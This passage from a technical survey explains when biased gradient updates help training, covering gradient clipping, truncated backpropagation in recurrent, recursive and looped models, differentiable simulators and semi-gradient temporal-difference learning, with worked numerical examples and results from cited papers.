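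Clipping the batch's average gradient introduces less bias than clipping each example's gradient separately. A batch of ten random examples has a 65% chance of containing at least one +19. If it does, its average is at least +1 and is clipped to +1. Otherwise the average is −1. The mean update is therefore about +0.30, which has the right sign, and with batches of 100 it rises to about +0.76. Clipping each example separately gives a mean update of −0.8 for any batch size.

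Whether the reversal does harm depends on the real objective. Let the model be a single number w, currently 0, with the loss ½(w − y)². The gradient is w − y, so the example above describes data in which 90% of the targets y are 1 and 10% are −19. The Huber loss, a standard tool for resisting outliers, replaces the squared error for large errors r = w − y with a straight line:

½r² if |r| ≤ c, and c|r| − ½c² otherwise.

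The Huber loss has derivative r for small errors and c or −c for large ones. This is the clipped derivative of the squared error, so clipping each example's gradient minimises the Huber loss. With c = 1, the minimum is at w = 0.89, while the squared error is lowest at the mean, −1. The clipped estimate is much better if the −19s are recording errors, because the correct value is then 1. But if they are genuine, like an insurer's rare large losses, the mean is the right answer and the clipped estimate has the wrong sign.

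The equivalence also holds for a linear model w·x, except that the Huber threshold becomes c/‖x‖, so examples with large inputs have less influence. In a deep network, the clipped gradients are usually not the gradients of any loss function.

### Curvature that grows with the gradient

The descent inequality relies on a fixed limit, L, on how fast the gradient changes. Zhang, He and colleagues estimated this rate of change while training an LSTM, a recurrent language model. It varied greatly, and it was higher where the gradient was longer. They therefore proposed a weaker condition, now known as generalised or (L₀, L₁)-smoothness:

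‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(w)‖.

The left side is the largest curvature in any direction. The function w⁴ satisfies this condition with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1, although no single L bounds its curvature, 12w², which grows without limit. Starting from w = 10, where the gradient is 4,000, gradient descent diverges at any fixed learning rate above 0.005. A rate of 0.004 is stable but takes about 3,100 steps to get from w = 1 to w = 0.1, where the curve is nearly flat. With the gradient clipped at 10, a rate of 0.1 is safe. The parameter moves by 1 per step from 10 down to 1, then takes about 120 more steps to reach 0.1.

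In general, a fixed learning rate has to be low enough for the steepest part of the path. Let M be the longest gradient at any point where the loss is no higher than at the start, and let Δ be the gap between the starting loss and its lowest possible value. To find a point where the gradient is no longer than ε, clipped descent needs at most

20L₀Δ/ε² + 20 max(1, L₁²)Δ/L₀

steps. Descent at a fixed rate needs at least

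L₁M(Δ − 5ε/8) / (8ε²(log M + 1))

steps on the worst function that meets the conditions. With L₀ = L₁ = 1, Δ = 10, ε = 0.1 and M = 1,000,000, these bounds are 20,200 and about 8.4 million. For convex losses, *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀, L₁)-Smooth Functions* (2025) gives a bound for noisy gradients in which L₁ likewise appears only in an additive term.

Both methods follow the true gradient's direction, so this is an improvement only over a fixed learning rate. Starting with a low rate and raising it later could achieve much the same. In *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness*, Lobanov and Koloskova (2026) treat such a warm-up as a form of clipping.

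In the experiments by Zhang, He and colleagues, the LSTM reached its best validation loss with a learning rate of 30 and a clipping threshold of 0.25. Clipping also gave the fastest training on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-20 reached 95.2% test accuracy. SGD with momentum matched that accuracy, so the image results are evidence for faster training but not for a better final network. In the ResNet, the link between curvature and gradient length appeared only with clipping and a high learning rate, probably because clipping lets training pass through sharply curved regions that would otherwise make it diverge.

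### Rare, enormous samples

Clipping also helps when a few samples have gradients large enough to ruin an update. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) measured the noise in minibatch gradients for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and for BERT, a language model. The ResNet's noise was fairly constant in size. BERT's was sometimes many times larger than average, and the estimate of its variance had still not settled after almost ten million samples.

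Noise of this kind is called heavy-tailed. The usual assumption is that E‖g − ∇f‖^α ≤ σ^α for some α between 1 and 2. When α = 2, this is the standard finite-variance assumption, but for smaller α the variance can be infinite. If it is, plain SGD fails even on the loss ½w². Each step replaces w with (1 − η)w − ηξ, where ξ is the noise, so E[w²] becomes infinite after one step for any fixed learning rate η.

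Clipping makes the variance finite because no sample can be longer than c, but it also introduces bias. If E‖g‖^α ≤ G^α, then

E‖clip(g)‖² ≤ G^α c^(2−α), and squared bias ≤ G^(2α) c^(−2(α−1)).

With α = 1.5 and G = 1, raising the threshold from 4 to 100 raises the bound on the variance from 2 to 10 and lowers the bound on the squared bias from 0.25 to 0.01. Longer runs need a higher threshold because noise averages out over many steps, but bias doesn't. With a suitable threshold, the gradient's length after K steps is at most proportional to K^(−(α−1)/(3α−2)), and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps when α = 2 and 32 times as many when α = 1.5.

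Clipped SGD trained BERT faster than plain SGD and reached a lower loss, but it still performed much worse than Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues improved on Adam's results by giving each parameter its own clipping threshold, based on its recent gradients. On a 12-layer BERT, the validation loss was 1.615 with their method and 1.718 with Adam. According to *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2026), it is still largely unclear why methods like Adam work so well under heavy-tailed noise.

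In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) prove that clipping each example's gradient before averaging also achieves the best possible convergence rate under heavy-tailed noise, if the threshold rises from one example in the batch to the next. They then trained AlexNet on CIFAR-100, but with a constant threshold.

| Clipping | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
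|---|---|---|
| None | 81.04% | 57.96% |
| Minibatch average | 81.16% | 58.84% |
| Each example | 88.85% | 64.64% |

Clipping the average gradient made little difference because it affected only 0.13% of the gradients, though other thresholds did no better. Clipping each example's gradient raised training accuracy even more than test accuracy, so the gain came from fitting the data better rather than from less overfitting. It made training take about 1.3 times as long, but it was still ahead after equal training time. However, the baseline was fairly weak, about 12 points below the AlexNet that Boeshertz and colleagues trained with backpropagation.

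### A floor that no learning rate removes

In those convergence proofs, the threshold rises for longer runs or larger batches. Koloskova and colleagues instead fixed the threshold c and assumed only that the noise has a variance of at most σ². They proved that clipped SGD can then get stuck while the true gradient still has a length of about min(σ, σ²/c). For any threshold, there is a loss on which the true gradient at every resting point is at least σ/12 if c is at most 2σ, and at least σ²/(6c) if c is higher. They also proved that the gradient length at which clipped SGD gets stuck never exceeds min(σ, σ²/c) by more than a constant factor.

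The proof uses a common value and a rare, distant one, as in the reversal example, where σ = 6. Clipped SGD on single examples settles, apart from random fluctuations, where the average clipped gradient is zero. In the example, 0.9(w − 1) + 0.1c = 0, so w = 1 − c/9. The true gradient there is w + 1 = 2 − c/9.

| Threshold c | Resting point w | True gradient there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.89 |
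| 6 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 12 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 18 | −1 | 0 |

A lower learning rate reduces clipped SGD's fluctuations around the point where it settles but does not move that point. Koloskova and colleagues found that in logistic regression, lowering the rate brought plain SGD to a smaller gradient but did not help clipped SGD.

At a threshold of 18, clipping no longer affects any example near the minimum, so the bias disappears. Zhang, He and colleagues avoided the floor this way in their proof for noisy gradients, which assumes the noise never exceeds a fixed length. This assumption excludes even Gaussian noise, and a single outlier in the data can push the required threshold very high. The floor also disappears when the noise is symmetric, because clipping then shortens opposite errors equally.

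### When the noise vanishes at the optimum

Lobanov and Koloskova's paper, from May 2026, explains why the floor often fails to appear in practice. A network with more parameters than training examples can often fit all of them. Each example's gradient is then zero, so there is nothing left to clip. They express this through the strong growth condition,

E‖g‖² ≤ ρ‖∇f‖²,

where g is the gradient of one random example. If each batch has at least 72(ρ − 1) examples and the learning rate is low enough, the floor disappears, and clipped SGD converges about as fast as it would with exact gradients. Averaging B examples divides the variance by B, so at this batch size the noise is typically at most 1/√72, or 12%, of the true gradient's length. That is rarely enough to reverse the direction.

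To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and estimated ρ during training. The highest value was about 106, so they chose a batch size of 128. The theorem would require a batch size of about 7,600, so the experiment does not test its condition. Clipped and normalised SGD still beat plain SGD after they tuned each method's settings separately. Lobanov and Koloskova add that plain SGD's best learning rate was 100 times smaller than the effective rate of the other two. These rates are not directly comparable, because the effective rate is the distance moved per step, while plain SGD multiplies its rate by the length of the gradient.

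The condition is less plausible for language models, which often train on each text only once and can never predict it perfectly, so some noise remains even at the best parameters. If this noise has variance σ² per example, the bound contains a floor of about σ/√B + σ²/(cB), which shrinks as the batch size B grows. Language models train on very large batches, so this result may be more relevant to them.

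### Clipping in language-model training

*ZClip* (2025) describes a 540-billion-parameter model whose training loss had more than 20 sudden jumps. Each time, the engineers had to return to an earlier checkpoint and skip several hundred batches. *AdaGC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that one bad gradient can do lasting damage because AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares.

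Global clipping, the usual protection, applies one threshold to the whole network's gradient. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that no fixed threshold suits the whole run, because gradients tend to shrink during training and spikes occur in different weight matrices at different times. AdaGC instead clips each matrix's gradient by comparing its length with a running average of that matrix's recent gradient lengths, measured after clipping. It eliminated loss spikes and, compared with global clipping, improved accuracy on standard tests by 1.32% for Llama-2 7B, 1.27% for Mixtral 8×1B and 2.48% for ERNIE 10B.

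Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *CAST*, training a 19-billion-parameter language model on 84 billion tokens (word pieces) with each of ten rules. Their method, also called CAST, clips the singular values of each gradient matrix. If a matrix has singular values of 10 and 0.5, global clipping at 1 turns them into about 1 and 0.05. CAST instead replaces each singular value σ with σ/√(1 + (σ/τ)²), which gives 0.995 and 0.447 when the threshold τ is 1. It therefore shrinks the larger value while keeping most of the smaller one, but this changes the gradient's direction even when there is no noise.

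The table shows results for seven of the rules. A spike is a step where the gradient, before clipping, was more than twice its median length over the previous 100 steps.

| Clipping rule | Validation loss | Spikes |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 1.8738 | 1 |
| Relative to the size of the weights (AGC) | 1.8856 | 52 |
| Singular values, fixed threshold | 1.8864 | 22 |
| AdaGC | 1.8872 | 6 |
| ZClip | 1.8937 | 75 |
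| Global | 1.8962 | 38 |
| Each entry separately | 1.9022 | 58 |

After the warm-up, the gradient exceeded the global threshold of 1 on only 10 of 4,500 steps, so global clipping had almost no effect for most of training. CAST, by contrast, altered about 88% of the eligible matrices at each step near the end of the run. Preventing spikes cannot fully explain the lower losses, since AGC had more spikes than global clipping and still reached a lower loss.

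Li, Tan and colleagues trained only one model per rule and none without clipping, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The threshold matters at least as much as the type of clipping. When they fixed CAST's threshold at 0.1, its loss rose to 1.9215, worse than with global clipping. *Gradient Clipping Beyond Vector Norms* (2026) similarly concludes that a threshold for singular values must balance noise against clipping bias.

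Nobile and Grohs tested a change that needs less computation on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Large batches often do not fit in memory, so software adds up the gradients of many small batches before each update, and the standard advice is to clip only the total. Clipping each of the 64 small batches instead lowered the validation loss by between 0.005 and 0.010 at all three learning rates they tried. Raising the learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.001 helped about six times as much. The highest rate they tried was the best, so a full search of learning rates might have changed the comparison.

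Clipping can also worsen the fit to the training data without reducing test accuracy. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) describes training RoBERTa, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Zeroth-order optimization estimates gradients from changes in the loss, without a backward pass. Clipping thresholds of 1 or less led to higher training loss than looser ones, but test accuracy stayed between 82.7% and 83.7%.

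### The price of privacy

Differentially private training limits how much any single example, such as one patient's medical record, can influence the trained model. The standard method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient at c, averages the results and adds random noise proportional to c. Clipping is necessary because a fixed amount of noise can hide only a contribution of limited size.

Raising the threshold reduces the clipping bias but requires more noise. Koloskova and colleagues show that DP-SGD has the same error floor as clipped SGD, plus error from the privacy noise. Larger batches do not remove this floor, because the bias arises before averaging. Lobanov and Koloskova's theorem does not apply here because it is about clipping the average gradient.

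The bias can also affect some groups more than others. Koloskova and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which under-represented classes had longer gradients, so clipping removes more of their influence. Limiting the influence of outliers is useful when rare examples are mistakes, but here it makes the model less accurate for people whose data are merely unusual.

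## When is it better to cut the gradient short in a long computation?

Clipping shortens an exploding gradient but doesn't change its direction. In a long computation that direction may be useless, because a few early steps can dominate the gradient. Truncation leaves those steps out of the backward pass. It still runs every step forward but backpropagates through only the last few, treating everything before them as a constant. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) calls the number of steps that receive a gradient the credit horizon.

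### One factor per step

Suppose a computation updates a state s by the same rule at every step, sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, θ), and the loss ℓ depends on the state after T steps. The parameters θ act at every step, so the chain rule gives a sum with one term per step:

dℓ/dθ = Σₜ (∂ℓ/∂s_T) J_T J_(T−1) ⋯ J_(t+1) (∂F/∂θ at step t).

The J's are the Jacobians of each state with respect to the previous one, and the term for step t contains T − t of them. If the Jacobians mostly stretch, the terms from early steps explode, and if they mostly shrink, those terms vanish.

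Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0 and follows sₜ = 1.5sₜ₋₁ + θ for 40 steps. Since 1.5⁴⁰ is about 11 million, raising the starting state by one millionth raises the final state by 11. The derivative of the final state with respect to θ is 1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5³⁹, or about 22 million. Keeping only the last ten steps gives 113, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. With a factor of 0.8 instead of 1.5, the full sum is 5.0 and the last ten steps contribute 4.5. Truncation therefore approximates the gradient well when the influence of earlier steps shrinks over time, but discards nearly all of the gradient when that influence grows exponentially.

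The truncated derivative of 113 discards nearly all of the true derivative, but it can still be useful because it has the right sign and a far more manageable size. Truncation can also reverse the sign, however. Suppose the last ten steps each contribute +1 to the derivative of the loss and the first thirty each contribute −1. The true derivative is −20, but truncating to the last ten steps gives +10. Training then lowers the parameter, even though the delayed benefit of raising it outweighs the immediate harm.

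In a chaotic system, even the exact derivative is a poor guide for training, because nearby paths separate exponentially at first but the states stay within a limited range. If that range is about 1, a derivative of 11 million can be accurate only for steps smaller than about one ten-millionth, and an ordinary training step is much larger.

Truncation also saves memory, because full backpropagation has to store the state at every step. When the Jacobians shrink exponentially, truncation loses little accuracy. *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property* (2026) considers long sequences cut into segments, where each segment lacks both the earlier states and the later losses. The error in a step's contribution to the gradient then shrinks exponentially with the step's distance from both cuts.

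### Exact gradients through simulated physics

A differentiable simulator computes how a physical system moves, and also the derivative of the outcome with respect to the controls. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, asked whether these derivatives help to train a robot's controller. They added random noise w to the controls and compared two ways of estimating the gradient of the average cost. The first-order method averages the exact derivatives of many simulated runs. The zeroth-order method needs no derivatives of the physics. In the simplest case, where θ is the control itself, it averages

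(f(θ + w) − f(θ)) w / σ²,

where f is the cost of a run and σ² is the variance of the noise.

If the cost is smooth, first-order and zeroth-order gradient estimates are both correct on average, and the first-order one is usually less noisy, but chaos can reverse this. When each step stretches the state by a factor of 1.5, the variance of the first-order estimate can grow by a factor of 2.25 per step. Suh and colleagues derive a bound on the zeroth-order variance that grows only linearly with the number of steps if costs are bounded. In simulations of a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system, the first-order estimate became noisier than the zeroth-order one as the runs got longer.

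Collisions cause a less visible problem. Suppose the cost rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of θ only 0.001 wide, as it might when a ball starts to hit a wall, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. In the middle of that interval, the average cost rises by 0.4 per unit of θ. The derivative of a single run is 1,000 with probability 0.0004 and 0 otherwise. In 96% of batches of 100 runs, every derivative is 0. The estimate and its sample variance are then both 0, so the estimate looks certain even though it misses the whole gradient. The zeroth-order estimate from 100 runs is 0.40, give or take 0.03.

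Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". With a true jump, the first-order estimate is always 0, no matter how many runs it averages, as is the gradient from backpropagating through a threshold unit. The zeroth-order estimate is still correct on average, so it is not a wrong gradient in the sense used here. When it does better, it does better than exact differentiation of individual runs, not better than the true gradient of the average cost.

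In a task where one block pushes another, the first-order method did better when soft springs modelled the contact, but the zeroth-order method did better when the springs were 100 times stiffer. In a task with friction, the first-order method improved faster at first, then got worse after an object slid off the box beneath it. The first-order method also missed many balls in a simple tennis game that the zeroth-order method learned to play. Near discontinuities, the two methods often ended at different minima, so more training would not have closed the gap.

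One compromise is to mix the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with the lower sample variance. In the ball example, the first-order estimate has a sample variance of zero, so it gets all the weight and the compromise fails. Suh and colleagues therefore limit its weight when the two estimates disagree too much.

In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (April 2026), Onoda, Parmas and colleagues repeated these experiments and confirmed that empirical bias occurs. They also found that the limit on disagreement needed separate tuning for each task, with settings from 0.005 to 100 million. With only ten samples, the method could switch entirely to the noisy zeroth-order estimate even where the first-order one was reliable.

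Their replacement checks whether the derivatives vary as much as the costs imply they should. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, it mixes the estimates only if

v₁ ≥ 2(1 − c)V/σ² − 2‖ḡ‖²,

where v₁ is the sample variance of the first-order derivatives, ḡ is their average, V is the variance of the costs and c is a tolerance. Otherwise it uses the zeroth-order estimate alone. In the ball example, V is 0.25 while v₁ and ḡ are usually 0. With c = 0.3, the right side is 0.35, so the test detects the problem. That one setting worked in all the original tasks, and any value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar results.

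On three standard control benchmarks, however, hidden bias mattered less than ordinary noise. Even when Onoda and colleagues made contacts 10 times stiffer for a simulated four-legged robot and 50 times stiffer for a hopping one, limiting disagreement did no better than plain variance weighting. Calculating the weights separately for each time step and each control gave the best results. The team also describes a 2022 method by Xu and colleagues that cuts each simulated run short and adds a learned estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

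### A one-step gradient and its fixed point

Truncation is also common in small networks that solve puzzles by applying the same layers many times. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such network, HRM, with 27 million parameters. It learns from about 1,000 examples and solves hard Sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI tasks, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A fast module updates its state twice, then a slow module updates once, and this cycle runs twice. Only the last two of these six updates receive a gradient.

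Wang and colleagues justify this with a fixed point, a state z* that another update would leave unchanged, so that z* = F(z*, θ). Differentiating both sides and solving for the derivative gives

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ = (I + J + J² + …) ∂F/∂θ,

where J is the Jacobian of F at the fixed point and I is the identity matrix. The series is valid if the powers of J fade. HRM keeps only I, which amounts to backpropagating through one step, so memory use stays constant however many steps the network takes.

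The one-step gradient can be a rough approximation even at a true fixed point. Suppose J multiplies one direction by 0.9 and another by 0. The full series multiplies them by 10 and 1, while the one-step gradient multiplies both by 1. If ∂F/∂θ has equal components in the two directions, the one-step gradient is 39 degrees away from the true one.

### The tiny recursive model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) argued in *Less is More* that HRM is unlikely to reach a fixed point. In the experiments, HRM makes only four updates before the one-step gradient begins. Wang and colleagues had shown a longer run in which the changes in the states got smaller but remained clearly above zero.

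Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) does not rely on a fixed point. A single two-layer network updates a working state six times, then its answer once. It does this three times, and backpropagation covers the whole third recursion. The table shows accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme (1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles) for TRM and for variants that each differ from it in one way.

| Version | Test accuracy |
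|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for working state and answer | 82.4% |
| No averaging of weights during training | 79.9% |
| Four layers, three working-state updates | 79.5% |
| Self-attention instead of a simpler mixing layer | 74.7% |
| Two recursions with two working-state updates each | 73.7% |
| One-step gradient | 56.5% |
| HRM, for comparison | 55.0% |

Returning to the one-step gradient lowers the score by 30.9 points, more than any other change, although the forward computation stays the same. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried backpropagating through only the last four of the seven updates, which did not help. Using a solver to find a true fixed point slowed training and worsened generalisation.

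But 14 of TRM's 21 updates still receive no gradient. Both models also repeat the whole procedure up to 16 times per puzzle, computing a loss each time and treating the state left by the previous repetition as a constant. The ablation is strong evidence that backpropagating through only two updates is not enough, but it does not test backpropagating through all of them.

These scores also depend on when training stops. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026), Glass, Zhang and Swoboda retrained TRM with two random seeds and a slightly different recipe. The best checkpoints scored 88.4% and 88.1%, but the final weights scored only 70.0% and 84.6%. Because the best checkpoints differ by only 0.3 points, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points, but comparing final weights would need more seeds.

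Later attempts to make the model actually reach a fixed point have had mixed results. Glass and colleagues trained two such models on the same 1,000 puzzles, and their best checkpoints averaged 71.1% and 73.6%. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) introduces the Contraction Mapping Model, which was trained with extra loss terms that push the state towards a stable equilibrium and reached 93.7%. It also has a different update rule and a loss term that spreads out its internal features, so its score does not isolate the benefit of convergence.

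### Changing only the backward horizon

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, ran a small recursive transformer for eight loops and varied how many of the last loops received a gradient. On ARC-AGI-1, the model solved 36.25% of tasks on the first guess when all eight loops received a gradient, 39.50% when the last five did, and 22.50% when only the last one did. The lead of five loops over eight is about 13 tasks in 400, and it disappears when the model gets 1,000 guesses per task. The paper's formula also leaves the early loops out of the loss, so the runs may differ in more than the backward pass.

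Truncation explains only part of a larger gain in the same paper. The complete model scored 53.8%, against 40.0% for the version labelled as lacking truncation. But that version's scores are identical to those of a plain looped transformer, which also lacks the convolution Gao and colleagues added. Their model with truncation but no convolution scored 45.3%, so truncation probably adds about five points.

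In September 2026, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*. Their network is given an arithmetic expression with three to eight digits and its result, and has to fill in the missing operators. Training and the in-distribution test use results from 0 to 101, while the out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses results from 102 to 201. Both tests use digit combinations that never occur in training.

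The network runs four cycles, each with two low-level updates and one high-level update, for 12 updates in total. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained it eight times with the same data, seed, optimiser and forward computation. They varied only how many of the last cycles received a gradient and whether it covered one or both low-level updates in each. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Cycles with gradient | Low-level updates per cycle | Total updates with gradient | In distribution, final | OOD, final | OOD, best checkpoint |
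|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 97.35 | 13.87 | 19.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 99.54 | 7.93 | 20.91 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 99.60 | 8.80 | 17.88 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 99.31 | 65.53 | 68.54 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 98.12 | 23.71 | 28.61 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 96.34 | 71.16 | 71.16 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 95.92 | 47.46 | 50.98 |
| 4 (all) | 2 (all) | 12 | 89.08 | 59.88 | 60.88 |

Choosing among the eight networks by in-distribution accuracy would have selected one of the worst on larger results. That network had the highest in-distribution accuracy, 99.60%, but never exceeded 17.88% on larger results and finished at 8.80%. Another network scored 96.34% in distribution and 71.16% on larger results. Both had gradients through six updates, so the choice of updates matters as well as the number.

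Full backpropagation scored 89.08% in distribution, the lowest of all, and 59.88% on larger results. The best truncated version beat it by 7 points on the first test and 11 on the second. All eight runs clipped gradients to a maximum length of 1, so excessive gradient length alone probably doesn't explain the full version's lower scores. Even the full version is partly truncated, because the network repeats the 12 updates up to 16 times and no gradient passes from one repetition back to the previous one.

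The experiment used one seed and one task, and accuracy does not rise and fall smoothly as more cycles receive a gradient. With both low-level updates included, OOD accuracy falls from 71% to 47% when a third cycle receives a gradient, then rises to 60% with the fourth. Within one run, it fell by 13 points between the best checkpoint and the end of training. The 11-point lead over full backpropagation could therefore be chance. The differences of more than 50 points are harder to attribute to chance, but those that involve full backpropagation favour it.

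### Looped language models

Some language models also run the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, trained nearly 600 such models, varying how many forward loops they ran and how many of those loops received a gradient. With model size, training text and the number of forward loops fixed, extending the gradient to more loops lowered the loss. The truncated gradient was never the better direction in this setting, so truncation could help only by saving computation.

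Cutting the gradient short saves a lot of computation because the backward pass through a loop takes twice as much as the forward pass. If one forward loop takes one unit, then T forward loops and B backward loops take T + 2B units. Eight forward loops therefore need 24 units with full backpropagation, but only 12 if the gradient covers just the last two. For a model that must run eight loops, Xiong and colleagues estimate that this truncation reaches the same loss with 34% less training computation, provided the saved computation is spent on a larger model and more text.

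Four loops with full backpropagation also cost 12 units, however, and they gave a lower loss than the truncated eight at all five model sizes. The loss fell from 2.521 to 2.493 for the smallest model and from 2.114 to 2.106 for the largest. Xiong and colleagues fitted a formula in which looping makes the repeated block as useful as a block with

exp[1.11(1 − T^(−0.24) B^(−1.02))]

times as many parameters. This equals 2.50 for four loops with full backpropagation and 2.18 for the truncated eight. The exponent of B is about four times that of T, so doubling the backward loops helps much more than doubling the forward ones. A designer who can choose both numbers should usually run fewer loops and train all of them. The advantage narrows as the models grow, though, and the largest had fewer than a billion parameters outside its embeddings.

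Merin (2026), in *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, measured how much of the gradient truncation discards in trained models. If g is the full gradient and gₖ is the gradient through the last k loops, the lost share is ‖g − gₖ‖/‖g‖. This is roughly ρᵏ when each loop multiplies the backward signal by ρ < 1. Parcae, a 140-million-parameter model run for 32 loops, had a lost share of 82% with one loop kept, 44% with four and 20% with eight. In another model, Ouro, the signal grew as it passed backward, and keeping two of the four loops lost 81%.

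Even a large lost share may do limited harm. In Ajalloeian and Stich's analysis of biased gradients, a lost share of r makes training without noise take at most 1/(1 − r²) times as long. If the share stays constant throughout training, this limit is 1.24 times for a share of 44% and about 3 times for 82%. When Merin fine-tuned Parcae for 600 steps, keeping the gradient through only one of 32 loops raised the loss by about 0.04, whereas training the loop at all lowered it by 0.18. These runs were short and started from trained models, which truncation has less room to harm. Merin also could not show that the lost share predicts the harm from truncation better than simple rules that need no measurement.

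### Why the best horizon may lie in between

Extending the backward pass to earlier steps adds both signal and noise. Suppose a computation has 40 steps, and the update j steps before the last contributes 0.8ʲ to the gradient, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 1.2ʲ. The full gradient is 5 on average. The table gives the error of the estimate when backpropagation covers the last k steps.

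| k | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 0.01 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 0 | 49,000 | 49,000 |

The best horizon is nine steps. Averaging 100 times as many samples divides the variance by 100 and raises the best horizon to 15 steps. A lower learning rate also lengthens the best horizon, because it averages out more of the noise.

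Truncating the gradient should therefore be better when early steps contribute more noise than signal, as they can in chaotic simulations. It is also better when memory or computation is scarce and the number of forward steps is fixed. It is worse when the last steps lack information that training needs, as with the one-step gradient on Sudoku, or when running fewer steps would save as much memory or computation.

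This account doesn't fully explain the arithmetic experiment, where the shortest horizons did very well in distribution and failed only on larger results. Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest that a short horizon lets the network fit regularities of the training range without learning a general procedure, while a long one makes training harder. Larger batches would help separate the explanations, because if noise causes full backpropagation's disadvantage, that disadvantage should shrink as the batch grows. Repeating all eight settings with several seeds would show whether the disadvantage exists at all.

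## Why does reinforcement learning use updates that are not the gradient of any objective?

Reinforcement learning often treats its training target as a constant, as truncated backpropagation does with early steps, even though the target depends on the same parameters as the prediction. The resulting update is called a semi-gradient. It can find the correct answer where the exact gradient finds a wrong one, but it can also diverge on a problem that the exact gradient solves.

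### Rewards, policies and values

Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop in which an agent, such as a game-playing program, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is at most 1, and lower values give less weight to distant rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return. The real objective is a policy with a high average return.

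The value function v(s) is the average return from state s under a given policy. It helps to improve the policy, because the agent can then choose actions that lead to states with higher values. The return from s is the first reward r plus the discounted return from the next state s′, so the correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)].

An agent could estimate v(s) by averaging complete returns, but it would have to wait for each return, and each one is affected by the randomness of every later step. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead updates the estimate after a single step, using r + γv(s′) in place of the return.

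### The term that TD learning drops

Suppose a network with parameters w predicts the values. After one step, the prediction differs from its target by the TD error,

δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s).

An obvious loss is ½δ². Both v(s) and v(s′) depend on w, so descending the full gradient changes the parameters by

Δw = ηδ(∇v(s) − γ∇v(s′)).

This is the residual gradient, which Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, proposed as a more stable alternative to TD learning. The TD update drops the second term:

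Δw = ηδ∇v(s).

Suppose a table stores a separate value for each state, with v(s) = 0 and v(s′) = 1. If the reward is 0 and γ = 0.9, the TD error is 0.9. Both updates raise v(s) by 0.9η, but the full gradient also lowers v(s′) by 0.81η. Lowering v(s′) closes the gap faster, but it changes the later state's estimate to fit the earlier one's, which makes v(s′) worse if it was already correct.

### Wrong values from an exact gradient

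Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. Without discounting, the correct values are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

TD learning finds them. It moves B towards 1, C towards 0, and A towards the average of B and C. The full gradient minimises the average squared TD error per episode, which is

½(B − A)² + ½(C − A)² + ½(1 − B)² + ½C²,

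where each letter stands for that state's value. Setting the derivatives to zero gives A = (B + C)/2, 2B = 1 + A and 2C = A, so A = ½, B = ¾ and C = ¼. More data or a better optimiser would not help, because these wrong values really do have the lowest loss.

The cause is the randomness of the step from A. The Bellman error of a state is its average TD error over everything that can happen next, and it is zero everywhere when the values are correct. Kobeissi and Bach (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Continuous Time and State in the Stochastic Setting*, split the loss into the squared Bellman error and a variance:

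E[δ²] = E[(E[δ | s])²] + E[Var(δ | s)].

| | Correct values | Values with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | ½, 1, 0 | ½, ¾, ¼ |
| Squared Bellman error | 0 | 1/16 |
| Variance | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Squared TD error | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The correct values have a large variance because B and C differ. Moving their values closer together lowers the variance by more than it raises the squared Bellman error.

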